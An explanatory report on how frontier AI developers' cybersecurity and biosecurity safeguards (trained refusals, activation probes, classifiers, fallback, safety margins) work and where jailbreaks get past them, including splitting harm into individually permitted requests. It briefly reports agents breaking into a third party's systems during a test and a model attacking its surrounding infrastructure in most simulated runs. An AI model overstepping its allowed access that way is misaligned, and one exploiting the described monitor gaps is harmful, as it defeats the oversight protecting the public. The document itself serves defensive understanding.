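# Bypasses of the cybersecurity and biosecurity safeguards on frontier AI models: how they are found, judged and patched

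## What is a restricted model, and what counts as a bypass?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, able to write software, answer research questions and work for hours on a computer with little supervision. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, judged that their strongest models had become good enough at hacking and biology to help someone do serious harm. Both companies sell these models to the public with safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model that stop it from giving dangerous help. This public version is the restricted model. Both companies also offer looser settings to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. A bypass, which most people in the field call a jailbreak, is a way of getting past a model's safeguards to obtain help that the developer meant to block.

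### One model, two configurations

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to any input. The developer also controls what users can get from the model by choosing which separate programs monitor requests and answers, and who may log in. The same weights can therefore be offered as two products with different monitoring or access.

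In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card, the testing report that developers issue with a new model. In it, Anthropic explained that it had withheld the model from general release because of the jump in capabilities, and was instead using it with a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as "two configurations of a new large language model". Fable 5 was for general use and had additional safeguards against tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners.

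Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months passed between a model that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards could contain and a public version of the same class. The underlying capabilities had not shrunk, since Mythos 5 scored higher than the Preview in both cybersecurity and biology. The case for public release rested on Fable's safeguards, and bypasses matter so much because anyone who gets past those safeguards completely has, in effect, Mythos.

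The current pair dates from 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model at the same price, with Fable open to all users and Mythos open to organisations that apply and pass a check. Someone who uses Fable 5.2 for ordinary programming may never notice the difference. When a safeguard flags a request, the system usually sends it to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. This is called fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5.

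Published scores suggest that the safeguards don't affect most scientific work but make a large difference inside a restricted domain. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, under standard safeguards for the public and under a setting named Daybreak Blue for vetted defenders. In one set of tests, the model had to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows that a software flaw is real. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a completion rate of 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

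Companies also divide up access in other ways. In November OpenAI introduced a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws, which it offers to security teams through an application process (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Restrictions also apply to models other than each company's top product. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1, and it equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

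### What the models can do in cybersecurity

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates its models against thresholds that it set in advance. If a model reaches the High threshold in a domain, OpenAI does not release it until it considers the risks sufficiently minimised. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

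Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies for that rating if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences against intrusion. The second ability is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

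Some of the evidence for the rating is weaker than it looks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspects that some of this material was in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was working on, then succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then tested Astra on flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws.

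Two expert-led trials are stronger evidence. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and allowed themselves to intervene only for safety and to validate results. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to go from limited to full privileges within 12 hours.

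Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, partly support the Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own browser and operating-system trials. OpenAI is withholding the product names and configurations because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot tell whether both groups meant the same thing by "hardened". The Critical rating is best read as OpenAI's judgement on mixed evidence, though there is little doubt that Astra is more capable than the previous model.

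Anthropic does not use OpenAI's scale, but its models' scores have risen similarly steeply. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 about two months earlier. On CyScenarioBench, which consists of long offensive operations, the score rose from 61.7% to 76.3% between the same two models. Anthropic lists 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on this benchmark, but warns that each company's score comes from different tasks, so the scores cannot be used to rank the companies.

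### What they can do in biology

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two thresholds for biology, at roughly the same levels. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could give people with only basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could stand in for scarce experts in work on novel weapons. Similarly, OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its Critical threshold concerns help for an expert pursuing a new one. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, and it has treated Opus 5.5 the same way. OpenAI rates Astra High. Neither company considers any of these models to have reached its higher threshold.

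The case that Astra has reached the lower threshold, High, rests largely on written tests of laboratory know-how. One has 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments, which specialists wrote for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Human virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI says Astra scored above its warning marks on three of its four tests at this level. On the fourth, which covers errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored below the expert mark of 54%. OpenAI describes the High rating as precautionary and acknowledges that studies of people working in real laboratories might overturn it.

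Safeguards also make capability harder to measure, because Astra refuses many questions in this area and its raw score can understate what it knows. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, where the expert mark is 80%, Astra's raw score was 63% and its second score was 90%, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two.

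To test whether a model crosses the upper line, OpenAI uses four prediction problems based mostly on unpublished experiments, such as predicting how a single change to a human protein will alter its function. Astra missed the threshold on all four, usually by a wide margin. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are hard to set and calls several of them preliminary.

Anthropic relies more on watching experts use the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November system card on one such exercise, in which participants worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours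 without the model. However, no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but not with how Anthropic reached it. He complains that the company has not made clear what result would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that the method will catch the decisive model in advance. The objection is fair, because a threshold with no stated number leaves much to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

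### Why the two domains differ

A security team has to find a system's flaws before an attacker does. Often it must also write a working exploit to learn which flaws are dangerous and which can wait. An attacker would ask the model for much the same help, so it is hard to tell from the wording of a request whether it is legitimate. That depends on who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system. Any limit tight enough to hinder attackers will therefore hinder defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged this before Astra's launch.

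Harm in cybersecurity also tends to build up over many steps. OpenAI assesses the risk of a whole operation because a user can spread individually acceptable requests over several sessions or accounts and combine the results. The worst cases OpenAI considers are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

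In biology, the main fear is that a model could help someone make a weapon capable of killing a great many people. Legitimate researchers also handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, so this knowledge is dual use too, and both companies have access programmes for life scientists. But far fewer members of the public need detailed help with such work than with securing software, and a population can't be protected from a biological weapon the way a program can be patched. A developer can therefore reasonably set stricter limits on public use in biology than in cybersecurity.

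For biological threats, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence, because its hypothesis is that a would-be attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many stages. If that is right, a bypass that works once and then fails is much less useful to them than one that keeps working.

### What counts as a bypass

A bypass occurs only when a user gets past the safeguards and the model gives the kind of help they exist to prevent. If a Fable user's question goes to an older Opus model and the user gets that model's ordinary answer, that is not a bypass. It is also not a bypass if someone talks a model out of refusing but gets a confident, useless reply.

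It also matters which safeguards were switched on. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores come from attacks on Astra alone, without the classifiers (separate AI systems that judge whether to block a request or answer) used in the public product. An attack that succeeds in these tests exposes a weakness in the model, but the rest of the system may still stop it.

Bypasses differ in how much they unblock. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because they come closest to turning the restricted model back into the unrestricted one and can provide the sustained help a long project needs. OpenAI thinks it likely that some exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive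 to find. Narrow jailbreaks can still be serious, and OpenAI also tracks those that unlock an important step toward severe harm.

Developers sometimes deliberately block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic temporarily widened for Opus 5.5. A technique that gets only these requests answered is a borderline case, because it defeats a safeguard but gives the user little dangerous help.

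Several other failures often go by the name of jailbreak, or appear in the same news stories, and are different problems:

- **A leaked system prompt.** This is the text of standing instructions that a company gives its model before a conversation starts. Its publication may embarrass the company or help someone who is looking for weaknesses, but it does not hand anyone an exploit or a pathogen.
- **A rude or offensive answer.** The model has broken a rule of conduct. It has not given the user any dangerous ability.
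- **Hostile text in material that an AI agent reads.** An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent working for somebody else obeys them. The user is the victim here, whereas in a bypass the user is the one attacking the safeguards. The usual name is indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI tests for it separately: Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in its internal evaluation. OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when users try to override a developer's instructions, which is much closer to a bypass, so the two vocabularies overlap.
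- **A model that acts against its users or beyond its instructions.** Nobody has to defeat a safeguard for this to happen.

The last of these can do the same damage as a bypass. OpenAI plans for both, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe cyber harm. Unauthorised actions had already led to a real intrusion. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when its assigned task was too hard. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

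## How do the safeguards around a restricted model work?

Developers put several safeguards around a restricted model because each one makes mistakes. Some are part of the model, some run alongside it while it answers, and some search records of past use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this arrangement "defense in depth" and says the layers together make the model very difficult to misuse.

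### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks Fable 5.1 to write a program that breaks into another company's server. The first obstacle is that developers train their models to decline harmful requests, so Fable may refuse.

Trained refusals are useful but uneven. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, with its production safeguards switched off. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, and to 99.53% when Anthropic added the standing instructions it uses on its own website. Reviewers also found that, as a conversation went on, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, the difference between them must come from safeguards outside those weights.

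One such safeguard is an activation probe, a small detector that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether an exchange needs attention. Activations are the many intermediate numbers a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity for a closer look. It should flag the request to break into a server, and it might also flag an innocent question about setting up a firewall. The person asking about the firewall notices nothing at this stage, because the flag only triggers the closer look.

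That closer look is done by a classifier, which on Fable 5.1 is a separate language model that Anthropic trained for this one job. Its output and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and added variations resembling the bypasses it worries about most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teaming systems. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model works as an agent, because it sees these tasks as the route to widespread abuse.

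If the system blocks the request, most interfaces fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic introduced this fallback with Fable 5 in June 2026 because it considered switching models a far better experience than a refusal, and it notifies users whenever the switch happens. The company also used the fallback for suspected distillation, the large-scale extraction of a model's abilities to train a competing model.

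Fallback worked so consistently in Anthropic's cyber capability tests that the company considers Fable 5.1 no more useful than Opus 4.8 for such tasks and publishes no separate scores for it. However, no attacker was trying to get past the classifier in those tests. Fallback also makes sense only if the developer is willing to let the public use the weaker model for the same tasks.

Other safeguards depend on an account's activity over time. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and gives its monitoring systems more context about those users' activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained this adjustable boundary into GPT-6 Astra itself, so the same model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from higher-risk accounts. Users with vetted access have looser limits.

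Finally, people and automated systems can review usage afterwards. This is too late to withhold an answer, but it can reveal patterns that no single exchange would show. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for new bypasses, attacks spread across many requests, and false positives. The company has promised not to train new models on this data, to log all human access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

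### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic's present classifiers grew out of a method it published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025). A classifier needs many labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and the method generates them from a "constitution", a list of written rules about which kinds of content to allow. One rule might permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

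With Claude's help, the researchers used these rules to write many artificial requests and answers in every category. They translated examples into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks to vary the training data. To reduce false positives, they also trained the classifiers on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor.

The resulting system used an input classifier to read the user's request and an output classifier to read the answer as the model produced it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. The *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) explains that the output classifier counters many common universal jailbreaks, while the input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier. Because the training examples come from written rules, developers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules, generating new examples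 and retraining the classifiers.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 artificial attack prompts. They reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing power. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed collection of attacks, but human attackers learn from their failures. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week that February, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it and found one universal jailbreak. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged that week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly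 triggered them.

### Judging the whole exchange

The 2025 design used separate classifiers to judge a request and its answer. Later testing showed that some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It assesses the request first, then checks each new batch of tokens in the answer, as the model generates it, together with everything that came before.

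The researchers, all from Anthropic, compared the designs by inviting people to attack them. Participants looked for one technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's answer. If a technique succeeded on more than five questions, the researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability.

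They recorded 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by more than half. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers, so it cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. That is a large added expense for a check that runs on every conversation, when almost all conversations are harmless.

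### How a cascade saves money

A cascade saves compute by running a small check on every exchange and a large check only on the exchanges that the small one flags. For example, if the small check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the large check uses 100, and 5% of exchanges are flagged, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the large check ran on every exchange.

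Developers set the first check to flag far more traffic than they intend to block, because its misses matter more than its false alarms. If it wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the developer has to run a second, more compute-intensive check, but the user still gets an answer. The second check never runs on a harmful exchange that the first one misses.

In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so screening had come to use most of the compute.

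Probes add almost no compute to the screening because they reuse activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, a probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. In the same units as before, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

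### What a probe calculates

The probe is a very simple formula. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* the constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe performed best when it used activations from every layer of the model.

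The probe is harder to train than the formula suggests, because the labels cover whole exchanges but the probe has to score an exchange that is still under way. If two conversations had the same harmless opening and only one later turned dangerous, ordinary training would label that opening "harmful" once and "harmless" once. This would push the probe towards a probability of 50% before anything had gone wrong.

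The researchers changed the training in two ways. First, they gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it was not penalized for scoring the shared opening as harmless. This also penalized confident false alarms heavily, which matters when a single flag can cut off an answer. Second, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single spike would not flag a whole exchange. In their tests, the two changes worked better together than either did alone.

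A probe and a separate classifier also work well together, because each can catch attacks the other misses. On a collection of past attacks, they picked out the same exchanges as most dangerous less often than two separate classifiers did. When the final system escalates an exchange, it combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

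The published comparison supports the claim that probes and classifiers make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal state. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show it.

### How much better is the successor?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system. They report compute use relative to their version of the older design, which they set at 100.

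| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% in 2025.

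The size of the reduction in refusals depends on which earlier system is used as the baseline. For a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a "shadow deployment", which records what a system would have done without acting on it. The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the older design in the researchers' own comparison refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, so most of the drop came from something other than the probe.

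The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer all eight questions. The same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities at the older design's rate and about 1.7 at the two-classifier cascade's rate. These counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

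A bounty can fail to turn up a universal jailbreak even when one exists. No bounty participant found one for the two-classifier cascade, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems differ

Anthropic modelled the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 on this work, with a probe to screen traffic and a classifier to help decide. OpenAI has built something similar. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust's summary of the GPT-5.6 system card, a fast classifier checks every conversation for cybersecurity or biology content, followed by a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply safety rules.

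OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and trust-based access. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. They monitor Sol and Terra, two models in the GPT-5.6 family, during sensitive work and can intervene. According to NeuralTrust, if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

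Cunningham and colleagues say that OpenAI's lightweight first check looks for a dangerous topic, while Anthropic's looks for attempted jailbreaks. The difference is less clear on Fable 5.1, where Anthropic describes the cyber probe as flagging traffic that is "cyber related". Looking for a topic sends more innocent traffic to the second check, but an attacker then has to hide the whole subject of the conversation, which is probably harder than hiding a harmful purpose.

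When a request is blocked, Anthropic's system usually switches to the weaker model automatically. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead gave ChatGPT and Codex users an option to retry the request on a less capable model.

The more important difference may be how much of the blocking comes from the model's trained refusals. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that approved defenders could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, but that the model still refused some requests. Logan Kelly, writing for the vendor Waxell, relays OpenAI's figures from a test of advanced offensive tasks. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% without the system-level ones. Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference on that test because the model itself declined or failed nearly every request.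 A version that OpenAI had trained for security work completed 95.0%.

Astra shows a different pattern, as its exploit-writing score rises sharply under vetted access. The tests may not be comparable, but such a large rise suggests that vetted access relaxes the model's own refusals as well as the checks around it. OpenAI has also put more work into Astra's refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

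Anthropic relies more on the outer layers than OpenAI does, at least for dual-use work. Fable shares a model with Mythos, which has to write exploits for vetted security teams. An attacker who gets past Fable's probe and classifier may therefore meet few refusals on the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol has heavier refusal training, so an attacker who gets past its outer layers still has to overcome the model's own refusals. That training also makes the model more likely to refuse legitimate defenders, which helps explain why OpenAI trained a separate model for them.

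Mowshowitz, reviewing the GPT-5.6 system card, guessed that OpenAI's layered safeguards were robust in practice for now. OpenAI acknowledges that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse.

### Why most blocked exchanges are harmless

Even a very accurate safeguard blocks many more harmless exchanges than harmful ones if harmful exchanges are rare. For example, a service might handle 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A safeguard that detects 99% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

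The safeguard blocks 99 harmful exchanges and misses one. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, or 0.05%, so fewer than one in 50 of its blocks stops a harmful exchange. Better detection would hardly change that proportion, since there is only one more harmful exchange to catch. The false-positive rate matters much more. At 0.38%, the safeguard would block about 38,000 harmless exchanges.

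The real share of harmful exchanges is unknown, and 100 in 10 million is an invented figure. But when harm is this rare, a single block is very weak evidence about the user. This is a strong reason to use fallback, which gives an innocent user a somewhat worse answer, rather than suspend an account after the first block.

Repeated blocks on one account are stronger evidence of bad intent than a single block, but each further block adds less because the blocks are not independent. A virologist, for example, may trigger a biology classifier every day for the same innocent reason.

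### Setting the safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The safety margin comes from deliberately setting the threshold low, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, and published the treatment it intended for each on Fable 5:

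| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
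| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The margin also gives some protection against bypasses. A technique that makes requests look only slightly safer than they are will mostly let through requests near the threshold, which were probably harmless anyway. An attacker needs a stronger technique to get dangerous requests through, because they are further from the threshold.

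The margin should be wider when a single missed exchange could do more harm. Suppose the developer of the illustrative service above lowers the threshold until the safeguard catches all 100 harmful exchanges, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.5%. The safeguard then blocks one more harmful exchange and about 45,000 more harmless ones. That would not be worth it if the missed exchange were a rude joke, but it might be reasonable if the exchange could help someone build a biological weapon.

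Anthropic chose a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries in the Sonnet 4.5 trial. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's classifiers covered far more subjects. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its previous models. Both companies accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users.

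A developer can narrow the margin by moving the threshold, which lets through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones, or by training a classifier that separates the two more accurately. Anthropic took the second approach in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results became much less likely to trigger a fallback, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

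In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifiers have become more accurate. The lower block rate alone doesn't show this, because raising the threshold for blocking a request would also reduce blocks.

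## Where can the safeguards fail?

Each safeguard around a restricted model relies on an assumption, for example that a harmful purpose will be recognisable or that a vetted user is who they claim to be. A bypass succeeds when one of these assumptions is false. Sorting failures by assumption helps defenders more than sorting them by technique, because a developer can block one technique while the safeguard still relies on the same false assumption.

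| What goes wrong | Layer affected first | Layer that should catch the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful purpose goes unrecognised | The model's trained refusals | Classifiers with a safety margin, then later review |
| A check covers too little of the context | Classifiers that judge one message or exchange | Monitoring of whole conversations and accounts |
| Separately permitted requests add up to something harmful | Refusals and classifiers alike | Monitoring across conversations, and action against accounts |
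| The developer or the model wrongly accepts an identity or authorisation | Access controls, or refusals if the claim comes up in conversation | The blocks and monitoring that still apply to trusted users |
| A product or route lacks the full set of safeguards | Whichever layers are missing | Trained refusals and later review |

### A harmful purpose goes unrecognised

A model can refuse a harmful request only if something marks it as harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that developers cannot specify every harmful intent to a monitor, because nobody can know them all in advance. Developers have to work from examples instead. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour the company has not yet observed in use. The synthetic examples extend coverage only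 to harms that somebody has already imagined.

The model's own judgement usually fails first. Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations with the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended. It also seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to harmful requests framed as legitimate. Neither pattern was pervasive, and Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that should catch such lapses in the public product. Classifiers also miss some dangerous content, which is one reason for the safety margin.

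Developers can also restrict types of work, so that they rely less on judging a user's purpose. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, for any user. It blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. This rule is easier to enforce than a judgement about motive, but it is cruder. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, and attackers sometimes benefit from flaws found in source code.

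### A check covers too little of the context

A check can miss harm when the evidence lies outside the material it covers. Anthropic's first classifiers evaluated requests and answers separately, a problem Anthropic addressed with an exchange classifier that evaluates them together. The same problem can arise across a whole conversation. OpenAI has built tests on self-harm and violence around conversations in which the user's intent can be seen from the whole but typically not from any single message.

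Misuse can also span several conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that standard monitors treat each conversation in isolation, and argues that detecting misuse requires "state", a record that carries over from one context to the next. OpenAI took a step in this direction with Astra by improving how its safeguards handle context across conversations. But OpenAI's monitors examine an account more broadly only after it has raised suspicion, so the narrower checks still have to catch the early signs.

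Some products make a longer record hard to assemble. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra to detect agents acting outside their users' instructions. Some requests from software developers reach OpenAI without a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into one history or pause the work automatically. The monitor isn't designed to catch malicious users, but any safeguard that depends on history would have the same problem with these requests.

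### Permitted requests add up to something harmful

More context helps a safeguard when some part of the record is plainly harmful, but much less when each part is acceptable on its own. For example, a building's floor plan, cleaning rota and lock manual are all ordinary documents, but together they could help a burglar.

Refusals and classifiers both apply the developer's policy, so they can both miss a harmful task that is split into requests the policy permits. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that 10 consisted of requests that its policy allows individually. Retraining a classifier to apply the same policy more accurately would not have stopped those requests.

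Dual use makes this failure hard to fix. It is often impossible to tell from the wording of a whole request whether a defender or an attacker wrote it, and it is even harder to tell from the individual parts, since many of them are routine programming or teaching.

Suppose a harmful project needs five parts, and for every person pursuing it, 2,000 people want each part for ordinary reasons. Blocking all five parts would turn away 10,000 legitimate requests to stop one project. Blocking one part would turn away only 2,000, but it would stop the project only if the project could not go ahead without that part and the attacker could not get it elsewhere. Attackers can often get it from a textbook or a weaker model.

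Developers are more willing to block legitimate work in biology, where Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 blocks dual-use content. OpenAI's monitor restricts some laboratory help for unvetted users, including troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses. In cybersecurity, Anthropic allows more routine flaw-finding because it judges that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. This is defensible, but it gives attackers more permitted tasks that they could combine to cause harm.

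The alternative is to detect the combination. OpenAI may act against an account for dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. Its responses range from additional monitoring to a ban. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may catch valuable defensive work. When a business serves many people through a single account, action against that account can affect all of them. OpenAI lets such businesses label each end user's traffic so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business, but this works only if the business supplies the labels.

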